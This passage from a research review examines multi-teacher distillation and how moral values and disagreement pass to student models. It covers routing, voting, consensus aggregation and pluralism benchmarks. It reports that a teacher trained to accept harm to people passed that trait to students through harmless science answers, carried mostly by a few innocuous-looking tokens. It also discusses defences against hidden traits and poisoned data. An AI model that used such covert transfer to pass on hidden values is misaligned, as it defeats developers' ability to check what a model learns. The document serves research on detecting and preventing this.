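Tang and Yen (2026) report a much larger transfer in *Imprinting*. They trained two variants of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, each with one continuation that accepts a risk of harm to people and one that avoids it. One variant learnt to prefer the continuations that accept the risk, and the other learnt to prefer those that avoid it. The training hardly changed either variant's accuracy on science and knowledge questions. The main test was ManagerBench, in which a model managing an operation must either pursue its goal or give it up to avoid a stated risk to people. Harm avoidance is the percentage of ManagerBench scenarios in which the model avoids the harm.

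Both variants and the unmodified model then answered the same science and technology questions. The researchers kept only the questions that all three models could answer correctly, along with one correct response from each. This left 6,943 questions, none of which asked for anything harmful. The researchers then trained a separate student on each teacher's responses. The table shows harm avoidance for the teachers and for the two student models with the largest gaps.

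| | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own score | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Students of the two opposed teachers differed by 27.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 23.5 for Granite-4.1-8B, or 88% and 75% of the difference between the teachers. Students of the unmodified teacher scored in between. However, the students did not reproduce the teachers' differences exactly. The harm-avoiding teacher scored only 5.7 points above the unmodified one, but their Qwen2.5-7B students differed by 13.1 points.

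It isn't clear why so much more passed to these students than to those of Liu and colleagues. One likely reason is that these students learnt from complete worked solutions averaging more than 500 tokens, while two of Liu and colleagues' three datasets had only one label per question. The traits and tests also differ.

Tang and Yen traced part of the effect to tokens that the teacher that wrote the response would choose but the opposed teacher would not. These tokens made up about 2% of positions, and they look harmless. The harm-accepting teacher's choices included "spread", "how" and "rather", and the other teacher's included "hold" and "outcome".

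When the researchers left these positions out of the training loss, the gap between students fell from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite-4.1-8B. Leaving out the same number of other positions did not clearly reduce it. The 2% of tokens at these positions therefore account for far more than 2% of the effect, but not all of it. The gap also remained when another model paraphrased the responses, in all nine combinations of paraphraser and student.

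The effect also occurred in on-policy distillation, with smaller gaps of 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite-4.1-8B. A developer who uses specialist teachers only to score mathematics and code may therefore still pass some of the teachers' values to the student.

Later DPO training on general safety preferences made students of the harm-accepting teacher avoid harm more often, but it did not remove the problem. After the same training, the harm-accepting teacher's Qwen2.5-7B student scored 39.3% on harm avoidance, while the unmodified teacher's student scored 52.1%.

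Transfer was weaker from a second family of teachers, based on Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, even though its two variants differed by 26.8 points. Ministral-8B students kept the full ordering of the teachers with smaller differences, Qwen2.5-7B students kept only the ordering of the two opposed teachers, and Granite-4.1-8B students hardly differed. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. The students' willingness to comply with harmful requests, a different aspect of safety, did not consistently follow their teacher's in either family.

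These results show that a teacher can influence a student's views through data on which all the teachers give the same answer. The student may therefore not simply keep or lose its teachers' disagreement on a given question. For example, if one teacher writes most of the mathematics data, it may have more influence on the student's moral views than its share of the moral data would suggest.

### Pulling a model towards a consensus

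*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined different models' moral judgements and trained a model on the result. Llama-2-13B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku judged 42,501 summarised dilemmas from the Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues also used. Each model scored how acceptable the act was, from 0 to 1, under justice, virtue, deontology (roughly, duties and rules), utilitarianism and common sense.

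The aggregation rule assumes that each dilemma has a hidden label, "acceptable" or "unacceptable", under each theory. It treats each model's score as a noisy reading of that label, with one average and spread for acceptable acts and another for unacceptable ones. An algorithm alternates between estimating these figures for each model and estimating the probability of each label, until the estimates stop changing much. The consensus is the final probability, and models whose scores separate the two labels more clearly influence it more.

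This rule can turn mild or divided opinion into near-certainty. A rough calculation from the models' published averages and spreads, assuming equal starting odds for the two labels, gives a consensus of about 0.99 when all four models score an act 0.6. If Claude and GPT-4o-mini give 0.7 and the other two give 0.3, the consensus is about 0.93, even though the panel is evenly split. If the two pairs swap scores, it is about 0.4. The rule produces extreme probabilities because it multiplies the evidence from each model as if the models' errors were independent, which is unlikely for models trained on similar text.

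Llama-2-13B agreed least with the consensus on deontology and utilitarianism, so Yuan and colleagues trained it to match the consensus on those two theories. They changed only a small added layer and the model's internal representations of the theories' names. Its F1 score against the consensus rose from 37.7 to 59.0 on deontology and from 41.6 to 49.8 on utilitarianism. With a fifth model on the panel, the gains were only about six points each. Since they tested the model on the same dilemmas they had trained it on, some of the improvement may not extend to new ones.

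The method failed with a panel of four Llama models that agreed only weakly. Training lowered the F1 scores of the model it was meant to correct from 39.8 to 37.9 and from 43.1 to 39.1. Yuan and colleagues see this as a virtue, since the method "does not fabricate a consensus where none exists". That seems too generous, because the aggregation rule still produced a consensus for every dilemma, and the training just failed to move the model towards it.

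They also intend to distinguish a plausible alternative view from a poor grasp of a moral theory. But they choose which models to correct by measuring disagreement with the consensus, which is high in both cases. Llama-2-13B was an old and fairly small model even then, so it may well have misunderstood deontology. But the same procedure would correct a capable model that understood the theory and applied it differently. The experiment shows that developers can train a model to agree more with a pooled moral judgement. Its measure of success rises as disagreement disappears, so it can't show whether any of the disagreement survived.

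### The nearest thing to a direct test

No one appears to have directly tested distillation from several different language models on contested questions yet. Tang and Yen ran the closest published experiment, a smaller one in which one student learnt from two teachers with different values. They replaced some of the harm-accepting teacher's responses with the unmodified teacher's responses to the same questions. The table shows the students' harm avoidance.

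| Share of responses from the unmodified teacher | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| 25% | 39.3% | 35.3% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 38.2% |
| 75% | 49.2% | 46.5% |
| 100% | 45.6% | 44.7% |

With an even mixture of data from the two teachers, the Granite-4.1-8B student scored 38.2%, close to the 36.4% midpoint between students trained on each teacher alone. The Qwen2.5-7B student scored 47.4%, well above its midpoint of 38.3% and statistically indistinguishable from the student trained on the unmodified teacher alone. The harm-accepting teacher's share of the data was a rough guide to its influence on Granite but a poor one for Qwen. Neither student simply adopted that teacher's values.

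A student that scores between its two teachers, avoiding harm in 47% of scenarios, might be uncertain in every scenario, or it might be certain in each one but apply a different threshold from either teacher's. The harm-avoidance score counts choices across scenarios, so it would be the same in both cases. The two teachers were also variants of one model, and they answered science questions on which they agreed.

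Other experiments with several teachers are less relevant to this question. In *DUET* (2026), a student learnt from three models, each made by a different method for removing knowledge of the Harry Potter books. Averaging the teachers' raw scores worked less well than using a single teacher, which the researchers attribute to conflicts between the teachers' ways of responding. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) instead filters out such conflicts, using agreement among several teachers to block unwanted traits.

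*Open-MOPD* (2026) directly measured disagreement among three teachers, specialised in mathematics, code and following instructions, by having each score every token that the student wrote. Disagreement counted as strong when one teacher gave a token more than about 2.7 times the probability that another did. This happened on only 3.9% of tokens in instruction-following tasks and 0.31% in mathematics, and the researchers conclude that it was unlikely to be the main obstacle to training. A similarly low rate would be much less reassuring on moral questions, because two teachers could agree on almost every word of an answer about euthanasia and still differ on the one that gives the verdict. In Tang and Yen's experiment, about 2% of tokens accounted for a large part of the difference in values.

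## What multi-teacher methods do when teachers conflict

Recent methods for training on several teachers mostly treat conflict between them as an obstacle. Researchers developed these methods for mathematics, code, science and similar tasks, where at least one of two conflicting answers is usually wrong. The experiments below don't include moral or political questions. But most of the methods follow a definite rule when teachers conflict, so we can work out roughly what they would do to the split panel (six teachers at 0.95 for "permissible" and four at 0.05) and the undecided panel (all ten at 0.59).

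### Sending each prompt to one teacher

The most common approach is routing, which gives each prompt to a single teacher. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the version that Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2-Flash. They first fine-tune a base model on general data. They then create the teachers by training copies of this model separately with reinforcement learning in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. The student starts from the same general model and writes a response to each prompt. A label on the prompt determines which teacher scores the response, and training reduces the reverse divergence from the student to that teacher at every token.

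To compare methods, Ma and colleagues set the student's starting score in each domain to 0 and the specialist's score to 1. On this scale, their student averaged 0.937. The next best method, reinforcement learning on all three domains together, averaged 0.882. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the other models trained this way, and notes that most implementations choose the teacher by domain label.

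Routing each response to one teacher also saves computation. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* uses twelve teachers, and having all of them score every response would take about twelve times as much teacher computation. The teachers have 250 billion parameters each and don't all fit on the accelerators at once, so the system loads one at a time.

If a developer routed a question about euthanasia to one member of the split panel, the student would learn a probability of 0.95 or 0.05, depending on which teacher handled that kind of question. The developer would see no conflict, because the other nine teachers would never score the response. If medical questions went to one teacher and legal questions to another, the student might even learn opposite verdicts on the same act, depending on how the prompt was worded.

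The specialists that developers actually use are less likely to disagree this sharply, because they usually start from the same model. Ma and colleagues found that this shared origin was critical for stable training, so their method is poorly suited to teachers from different companies, which are more likely to disagree. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant in which the training signal is the difference between each specialist and the model it started from, so a moral view that a specialist inherited unchanged would produce no signal.

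Routing doesn't confine a teacher's influence to its own domain, since a teacher's values can pass to a student through unrelated data. Domains with long responses also supply more of the training tokens, so *Open-MOPD* balances the domains' shares.

*Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) reports that the other recent multi-teacher methods it reviews have only one teacher evaluate each response. Its own method has more than one teacher evaluate the same response and uses their agreement to decide how much credit each token receives. On a contested question, the verdict might therefore receive less credit than the uncontroversial wording around it, which would leave the student closer to its earlier view.

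### Selecting the teacher that is right

A domain label is only a rough guide to which teacher is right. In *Learn from Whoever Is Right*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one teacher each for chemistry, materials science and physics. The teacher for the question's subject answered 52.9% of the training questions correctly, but at least one of the three was correct on 65.7%.

Their method therefore has every teacher answer every question before training, and a program compares the answers with the key. During training, the student writes eight responses to each question, and only the teachers that answered it correctly critique the incorrect ones. A filter discards any critique that reveals the answer. A slowly updated copy of the student then reads the remaining critiques, along with one of the student's correct responses if there is one. The student learns to match this copy's token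 probabilities without seeing the extra material.

For Qwen3-8B, average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 67.1%, and accuracy in the weakest subject rose from 49.3% to 64.1%. The average also rose for one of the other four students but fell by 2.6 to 4.0 points for the remaining three. The test set had only 79 questions per subject.

This method can't run on the split panel until someone supplies an answer key. If the key is "permissible", only the six permissive teachers provide critiques, and if it is "wrong", only the other four do. In both cases the student learns the key's answer, and the split among the teachers affects only how many critiques the student receives.

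Sun and colleagues propose a way to select teachers without an answer key or domain labels. Their method, TrustMOPD, rests on the observation that specialists differ most from their shared starting model on prompts from their own domain. At each token, it measures how far teacher $k$'s next-token preferences have moved from the starting model's. It divides this distance $\rho_k$ by the teacher's average distance $\mu_k$ on a sample of prompts, and gives the teacher the weight

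$$w_k = \frac{(\rho_k/\mu_k)^\gamma}{\sum_j (\rho_j/\mu_j)^\gamma}$$

where an exponent $\gamma$ above 1 concentrates the weight on the highest-scoring teachers. The student then minimises the weighted sum of reverse divergences, so it learns a weighted geometric mean.

Sun and colleagues compared the student with a system that sends each test question to the right specialist. When every training prompt belonged to one domain, TrustMOPD closed 91.5% of the gap between the untrained student and this system, while equal weights closed 54.4%. When most prompts combined two skills, TrustMOPD closed 98.0%, while the best alternative that used no labels closed 54.5%.

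"Reliability" here means that training has changed a teacher, not that the teacher is right. Suppose the starting model gave "permissible" a probability of 0.95, the six permissive teachers kept that view, and training moved the other four to 0.05. The six would have almost no distance from the starting model on the verdict, so nearly all the weight would go to the four, and the student would learn a probability near 0.05. If the starting model had given 0.05, the same teachers would produce a student near 0.95. The method would favour whichever group had moved furthest from the starting model, whatever its size. It also couldn't directly compare teachers from different companies, because they have no common starting model.

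### Merging several rationales into one

In *Exploring Knowledge Purification in Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, Jin, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained small student models on multiple-choice questions, using the correct answers and the teachers' written rationales. Accuracy was highest with two teachers and fell when they added a third. For the middle-sized student, it was 53.6% with one teacher, 55.3% with two, 53.1% with three and 52.8% with four. They attribute the drop to conflict between the rationales but didn't isolate it from other causes. The third teacher answered only 23% of one dataset's questions correctly, so poor rationales may also have contributed.

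Their remedy is to give the student one rationale per question. In the merging version, four teachers each write a rationale, GPT-4 combines the four into one, and the student trains on that rationale and the correct answer. Four other versions choose one teacher's rationale and discard the rest. The table shows average accuracy for the merging version and the two best versions that choose.

| Student size (parameters) | Correct answers only | All four rationales | GPT-4's merged rationale | One chosen by question similarity | One chosen by reinforcement learning |
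|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 million | 43.5% | 42.4% | 42.0% | 45.7% | 44.6% |
| 248 million | 53.1% | 52.8% | 53.4% | 56.6% | 56.7% |
| 783 million | 63.2% | 62.5% | 63.3% | 67.2% | 67.6% |

Merging was hardly better than using all four rationales and about the same as using none. Choosing one rationale gained up to five points. The reinforcement-learning version also relies on an answer key, because it blanks out the rationale of any teacher that answered incorrectly.

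For the split panel, GPT-4 would receive six arguments that the act is permissible and four that it is wrong. It might write an argument for one side, and the student would be trained only on that side. Or it might summarise both, and the student would learn to present both sides every time. Merging is the most natural of this section's methods for putting opposing views into one response. But the student would learn one standard reply instead of a spread of verdicts, and the balance of that reply would depend on GPT-4 and its instructions as well as on the teachers.

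Developers can also merge the teachers' parameters directly. Simple averaging scored only 0.328 on the scale of Ma and colleagues, while a more careful method of merging reached 0.857. *P²-MOPD* (2026) treats a mixture of the student's and teachers' parameters as a single model and adjusts the proportions during distillation. A model with averaged parameters may not give averaged verdicts, so a developer would have to test what merging does to the split panel.

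### Following the majority

Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher*, use a majority vote at each token. The teachers are copies of the student that are given different parts of a worked solution. The student writes a response without the solution. A teacher supports a token in that response if it gives the token a higher probability than the student does, and opposes it otherwise. The method discards the smaller group and trains the student towards the teacher in the larger group whose distribution is furthest from the student's.

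Average accuracy on mathematics problems rose by up to 5.9 points over the original model. In a preliminary test with seven candidate teachers, the most helpful one belonged to the majority 78% to 91% of the time. But even a teacher picked at random would belong to it at least 57% of the time, because a majority of seven contains at least four.

With the split panel, the six permissive teachers outvote the other four whenever the student's probability for "permissible" is between 0.05 and 0.95, so the student moves towards 0.95. With the undecided panel, it moves towards 0.59. The method keeps each teacher's uncertainty but discards the disagreement between teachers, so the panel with two firm camps produces the more confident student.

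*Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that uses no separate teachers or answer key. A model generates ten solutions to each mathematics problem, and the method groups them by final answer. It then gives a frozen copy of the model one solution from the largest group and trains the model to match this copy's token probabilities on a fresh attempt. A second loss term lowers the probability of solutions with minority answers. Average accuracy rose by 2.6 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 6.4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The penalty on minority answers accounted for 0.9 and 1.8 points of these gains, respectively.

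Guo and colleagues warn that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness and that training on a false consensus can amplify it, so they keep the penalty small. On a contested question, training could amplify even a true majority. Suppose a student has learnt a probability of 0.59 for "permissible" and writes ten answers. The majority answer will be "permissible" 61% of the time and "wrong" 18% of the time, with ties making up the rest. Training on the majority answer would probably make "permissible" more likely to be the majority next time, so a slight preference could grow into near-certainty, much as in the self-distillation experiments described earlier.

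### Why a checkable answer matters

Removing conflict makes sense when answers can be checked. When He and colleagues used guidance from all three teachers on every question, whether or not the teachers had answered it correctly, half of the answers behind that guidance were wrong. The student's average accuracy was 6.6 points lower than with the full method, and lower than its starting accuracy. In this setting, a teacher excluded from a question has usually answered it incorrectly.

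Voting also has a theoretical justification. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) studies predictors trained on different random samples of the same worked solutions. Even if every predictor makes a mistake somewhere, most of them usually choose the correct token at any given step, so a vote at each token can produce an entirely correct solution. For solutions of 1,000 tokens, about 18 predictors are enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability, and a single model can then learn to reproduce the vote. The proof assumes that a single correct generator produced all the training solutions, so a predictor in the minority is either wrong or correct when the others are wrong.

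Contested questions don't fit this assumption. A developer can learn something about a teacher's chemistry from a failed chemistry check, but a failed check on euthanasia shows only that the teacher disagrees with whoever wrote the answer key. Replacing the key with a judge model or a majority vote makes the procedure easier to run, but it still treats one verdict as the standard for the others. He et al. acknowledge that their method would need a reliable alternative where exact answers aren't available.

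Many moral questions also depend on facts, which are still useful to check. Two teachers may disagree about euthanasia partly because one has the law wrong. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Who Teaches Which Token?*, check the parts of an answer separately, which would suit such questions better than a single verdict on the whole. They divide each reference solution into criteria, such as a correct calculation or a correct mechanism. If the student fails a criterion, the method tests whether a specialist's own answer does better on it. The specialist teaches only if it does, mostly on the tenth or so of the student's tokens to which it assigns the lowest probability.

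With a 4-billion-parameter student, the method raised average accuracy on scientific reasoning from 53.0% under reinforcement learning alone to 55.0%. Without the check on the specialists, accuracy fell to 50.6%. If no specialist does better on a criterion, the method doesn't teach it. A developer could use this rule to correct a student's account of the law and leave the verdict unchecked. The student would keep its existing moral leaning, so the method would remove factual errors without passing on the teachers' moral disagreement.

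### Keeping only what all teachers share

*Defense via Consensus* presents a method for keeping one teacher's unwanted traits from reaching the student, including traits hidden in data that looks harmless. The method trains a separate teacher on each of several datasets for the same task, starting each time from the same base model. The teachers then write new responses together. At each position, the method takes the lowest probability that any teacher gives each token, rescales these minimums to add up to 1, and samples the next token from the result. The student is a fresh copy of the base model trained on these responses.

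In one test, every dataset taught the model to end its replies with a joke, but each also carried its own hidden preference, for pandas or eagles. The method reportedly suppressed the preferences and kept the jokes. In another test, it reduced unsafe medical advice and kept the model's ability to classify users' requests.

The method assumes that more datasets teach the wanted behaviour than teach any one unwanted behaviour. A minority moral view also has few supporters, so the rule does not distinguish it from a poisoned dataset.

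For the split panel, however, the minimum still reflects the minority's view. The lowest probability is 0.05 for both "permissible" and "wrong", so after rescaling, the student's target is 0.5 for each. The target would be the same if nine teachers were permissive and only one was strict, so the student would look maximally uncertain whatever the size of the camps. The undecided panel's target stays at 0.59.

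The result changes when "it depends" is a third answer. In the earlier example with two opposed teachers, the geometric mean raised the probability of "it depends" from 0.29 to 0.63, but the minimum raises it to 0.94. A student trained on the minimum would hedge almost every time, although each teacher takes a side in 71% of its answers.

The paper also proposes a version that keeps only the changes from the base model that all teachers share. If the base model gives "permissible" a probability of 0.7, then six teachers have raised it to 0.95 and four have lowered it to 0.05. They share no change, so the rule restores 0.7, and the student would express the base model's view, which none of the ten teachers holds. Another variant keeps a change if enough teachers share it. With a threshold of five, it would presumably keep the six teachers' change and discard the other four's.

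Less drastic rules may also stop hidden traits. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) found that averaging the outputs of teachers with different random starting values stopped the transfer in its experiments, and that the effect grew with each extra teacher. An average retains openly expressed disagreement better than a minimum does, so developers might be able to block hidden traits without giving up minority views. Averaging may not offer the same protection when the teachers share a starting model, as the specialists in most routed systems do.

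### A shift that average losses did not reveal

A student can drift towards one teacher's behaviour without any clear sign in the average loss. In *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, Shen, Chen and Mao (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with two teachers, one specialised in calling software tools and the other in replying directly. A label assigned each conversation to the appropriate teacher. They compared the two teachers' shares of the training signal in three ways, including the number of tokens each supervised and the average divergence per token, and found no statistically clear difference.

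Yet the student called a tool in 14.2% of the conversations where it should have replied directly, compared with 4.9% for a separate model trained on a mixture of both kinds of example.

The cause was a common bandwidth-saving method in which each teacher sent only its 32 most probable tokens at each position, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. For the direct-reply teacher, these tokens held 99.99% of the probability, but they included the token that starts a tool call for only 0.4% of prompts. This teacher therefore almost never corrected the student for giving that token too much probability. The tool teacher always included the token in its list and reinforced it.

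Adding the missing token to the direct-reply teacher's list at every position cut unnecessary tool calls to 3.7%, but it also reduced the share of necessary calls the student made from 91.5% to 79.1%. Adding the token only at the first position left unnecessary calls at 13.5%, because the student began with ordinary text and called the tool later.

The opening verdict of a moral answer could behave similarly. Under reverse divergence, a tiny probability from one teacher normally works almost as a veto, but if the verdict is missing from that teacher's short list, the student may never be penalized for giving it. Teachers that accept the verdict would still reinforce it. The split panel's minority probabilities of 0.05 are large enough to avoid this problem, but the tiny probabilities that safety training produces may not be.

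Truncation can avoid this failure if the probabilities aren't rescaled. Ma and colleagues take this approach in one version of their method, which also uses a short list. Their loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher's probability for every listed token, which also limits how much probability the student can give to all other tokens. With the same teachers and routing, the choice of loss could therefore change what the student learns on exactly the tokens where the teachers conflict.

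### What developers measure before and after

The researchers found the tool-calling problem because they tested for that behaviour. A developer would similarly need to test a student model on contested questions to find out whether multi-teacher training had changed its values.

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* compares Xiaomi's student model before and after multi-teacher distillation on twelve benchmarks covering mathematics, code, general knowledge, chat, creative writing, tool use and web search. Although the training included specialised work on safety alignment, neither this comparison nor the report's later one with other developers' models tests safety, moral views or pluralism. In their own experiments, Ma and colleagues compare methods only on mathematics, instruction following and software engineering.

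The MiMo-V2-Flash results also suggest that a student can get worse at skills that weren't targeted. Its score for competition mathematics rose from 89.3 to 94.1, but its score for creative writing fell from 90.1 to 86.2. Its web search score improved from 42.5 to 45.4 but stayed well below its best teacher's 51.7. The creative-writing and web-search scores seem to conflict with the claim that the method "preserves peak performance of the strongest teacher across all domains". The creative-writing score measures quality, so its fall doesn't show that the student's writing became less varied.

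Some of the narrowing may happen while the teachers are being trained, before distillation. For helpfulness and safety, Xiaomi had a language model judge responses against detailed rubrics and reference answers. In *DeepSeek-V4*, each specialist learns from reward models based on its domain's success criteria. If one rubric determines how a teacher answers a moral question, comparing the student before and after distillation would not reveal which views the rubric had already excluded.

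## Students trained to state several views

A student that gives nearly the same verdict every time can still describe its teachers' disagreement in each reply. Post-training already pushes models in this direction. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) finds that much of the apparent loss of variety after alignment training occurs because the trained model drops irrelevant material and writes longer responses that combine the content of several of the base model's samples. A developer could also deliberately train a student to state several views.

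### Distilling reasons for and against

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) distilled lists of moral considerations from GPT-4 into a smaller model. It started with 31,000 situations that people had typed into an earlier moral-judgement demo. For each one, GPT-4 listed the relevant values, rights and duties, 218,000 in total, and marked each as supporting the act, opposing it or depending on context. If someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, for example, the friend's well-being supports the lie and honesty opposes it.

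The student, called Kaleido, came in sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. It learnt to generate considerations, rate the relevance of each, label which side it supports and explain why. To answer a query, the full system generates 100 candidate considerations, discards those the student scores as irrelevant and removes near-duplicates.

All three annotators approved of 91% of the considerations they checked in the data, and they suggested a missing one only 0.35% of the time, although approving a list takes much less effort than thinking of what it lacks. Among a further 613 annotators, recruited to include marginalised groups but all living in the United States, agreement with the considerations did not differ significantly between groups.

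In direct comparisons with GPT-4, people preferred the largest student's list 58.3% of the time and judged its coverage better 71.1% of the time. Part of this advantage probably comes from length, since the student listed 8.3 considerations on average and GPT-4 listed 7.0. When the researchers set a 3-billion-parameter version to list only five, its win rate fell from 55.5% to 39.0%. The filtering also helped, as a model of the same size that learnt from the same data but wrote its list in one pass won only 42.5% of comparisons. A student may therefore have learnt more considerations than it mentions in an ordinary reply.

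To find out whether Kaleido's outputs tracked human variability, Sorensen and colleagues turned its lists into verdicts. For an act $a$, they added up the considerations $v$, multiplying each one's relevance $R$ by its probabilities of supporting or opposing the act, $V$:

$$V(a) = \sum_v R(v \mid a) \times V(v \mid a)$$

The entropy of this verdict was generally higher for moral scenarios that another research team had classed as ambiguous, and for social norms that annotators thought would divide people. The researchers had not trained the student to predict ambiguity or disagreement, so this is evidence that a model can learn where people disagree from lists of competing reasons. But the test only separated clear cases from disputed ones, and did not check whether a 60 to 40 split among people produced a similar split in the verdict. Kaleido's relevance scores, which weight the sum, correlated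 at only 0.25 to 0.31 with the share of people who found a consideration relevant. The largest model had the lowest correlation, and the researchers suspect that it was overconfident.

The relevance scores are weak because the student learnt to predict its teacher's lists, a problem that applies to distillation generally. During training, a consideration counted as relevant if GPT-4 had listed it for that situation. Kaleido shows that a student can learn to name considerations on both sides, but because GPT-4 was the only teacher, it doesn't show that a student can preserve a disagreement between models.

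### Asking people whether a response represents them

A list of views is useful only if people hold those views. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a response can be diverse and still include positions that nobody in the relevant population supports. Only 4 of the 38 entries in their classification of the literature test coverage of views against a defined human population.

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how many of the public's viewpoints a model's responses represent. The researchers asked 1,208 Americans to write their views on three questions each, from a pool of 60, and to vote on other participants' statements. An algorithm grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. Participants also rated how well responses from eight models represented their perspective, from 1 to 5. A response covers a viewpoint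 if that group's average rating is at least 4, and a model's score is the average share of viewpoints its responses cover.

On gun control, for instance, the researchers found six viewpoints. A response that represents only supporters of stricter laws and people with a mixed position covers two of the six, so it scores 0.33. A weighted version of the score counts participants instead of viewpoints. It gives the same response 0.66 because 61% of participants wanted stricter laws and 5% held the mixed position.

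The eight models averaged 0.39, well below the maximum of 1. On the weighted version, seven scored below 0.524, the score a model would get by representing only the largest group on every question. People who share a view may disagree about whether a text represents it, so the threshold of 4 may be hard for any response to reach.

The most relevant score for distillation counts a viewpoint as covered when any of the eight models' responses covers it, which raises the score to 0.687. Different models evidently represent different people, so a student that combined its teachers' answers might cover more views than any one of them. The score is probably too optimistic, because with about 60 people per question, some groups are small and their ratings noisy, and taking the best of eight noisy ratings inflates the total. A group that felt represented by one model's whole response might also feel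 less represented by two sentences in a longer one. Even with this optimistic score, almost a third of the viewpoints had no model that represented them.

### Rewarding a model for covering more views

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small student models to present several perspectives without being asked to. They removed near-duplicates from the Kaleido dataset and added perspectives until every situation had at least five. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, wrote 16,000 example responses, each with a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. The students first learnt to imitate these examples, which is ordinary distillation, and then went through reinforcement learning.

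The reward has three parts. Coverage earns up to 1.5 points, depending on the share of reference perspectives that the response matches. A similarity model identifies matches, and each reference can be matched only once, so two sentences about honesty don't count as two perspectives. Uniqueness earns up to 0.3 points for a list without repetition, and format earns up to 0.2. Without the uniqueness reward, responses kept getting longer during training because padding raised the chance of a match.

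The table compares the trained students with models that were instructed to give several perspectives. The students received no such instruction. The first test uses situations from the same dataset as the training and scores, out of 100, how strongly the response implies the reference perspectives. The second is a version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark in which a language model replaces the human raters.

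| Model | Own test, instructed | Own test, trained | Overton benchmark, instructed | Overton benchmark, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 34.0 | – | 0.421 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | – | 0.441 | – |

Training improved every student's scores on both tests, but by much less on the Overton benchmark than on Fu and colleagues' own test. They emphasise that their trained Qwen2.5-3B beat the much larger GPT-OSS-20B by 37.4% in relative terms on their own test, but the same student scored well below GPT-OSS-20B on the Overton benchmark. GPT-4 wrote most of the paper's references and people only reviewed them, although the paper calls them human perspectives. Much of the improvement on Fu and colleagues' test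 may therefore come from matching GPT-4's way of listing considerations more closely.

Different perspectives in this dataset can also support the same verdict. Five perspectives on reading a partner's messages could be privacy, trust, honesty, respect and autonomy, all counting against it. A student could get a full score for coverage without mentioning that some people think the act is justified. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) shows the same gap in book reviews by models and by people. The models did considerably better at covering the topics people raised than the perspectives people took on them.

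Modular Pluralism, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps a separate model for each community instead of training a single student, and merges the models' contributions only when a user asks a question. In Fu and colleagues' version, six copies of Mistral-7B were each trained on a different collection of text, and Qwen3-14B combined their comments into one answer. This system scored 39.2 on the first test and 0.389 on the Overton benchmark. The trained 3-billion-parameter student scored higher on the first test and lower on the second.

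Running seven models for each answer is slow and expensive, but it preserves the disagreement in the separate models even when the merged answer leaves it out. A developer can prompt each community model separately and check whether the combined answer represents its view. With a single student, this check requires keeping the teachers or a record of their answers. Either way, merging can lose the proportion of teachers that favored each view. If the split panel's six permissive and four strict teachers became ten modules, an answer of the form "some argue... others argue" would read the same as one for a panel split nine to one.

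### What developers count as an even-handed answer

Covering many views is different from seeming neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores for viewpoint coverage with an earlier study in which people judged the political slant of models' responses. The more neutral a model seemed, the fewer viewpoints it tended to cover, with a correlation of −0.41. A bland centrist answer might seem neutral because it offends nobody, yet represent few people's views. But the comparison included only seven models and 15 questions. With seven models, a correlation this strong would appear by chance more than a third of the time even if the two measures were unrelated. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, treat the correlation as proof that pluralism is more than centrism. The evidence is too weak to prove that, and the two are different by definition anyway.

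Developers mostly test for neutrality or symmetry. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test by Anthropic, which makes Claude. The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposing sides, such as two requests for persuasive essays, and another model grades the responses. A pair counts as even-handed if both responses are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported, so a model can do well by writing two one-sided essays of equal quality. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, but only 46% and 35% of their responses acknowledged opposing views, which the test measures separately. The lower rates aren't necessarily a fault, since many of the prompts ask for advocacy.

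Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 acknowledges opposing perspectives in political discussions substantially more often than its predecessor. The Claude 5.5 models scored 99% for even-handedness, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to measure further improvement, and the test was never meant to reveal a model's own leanings.

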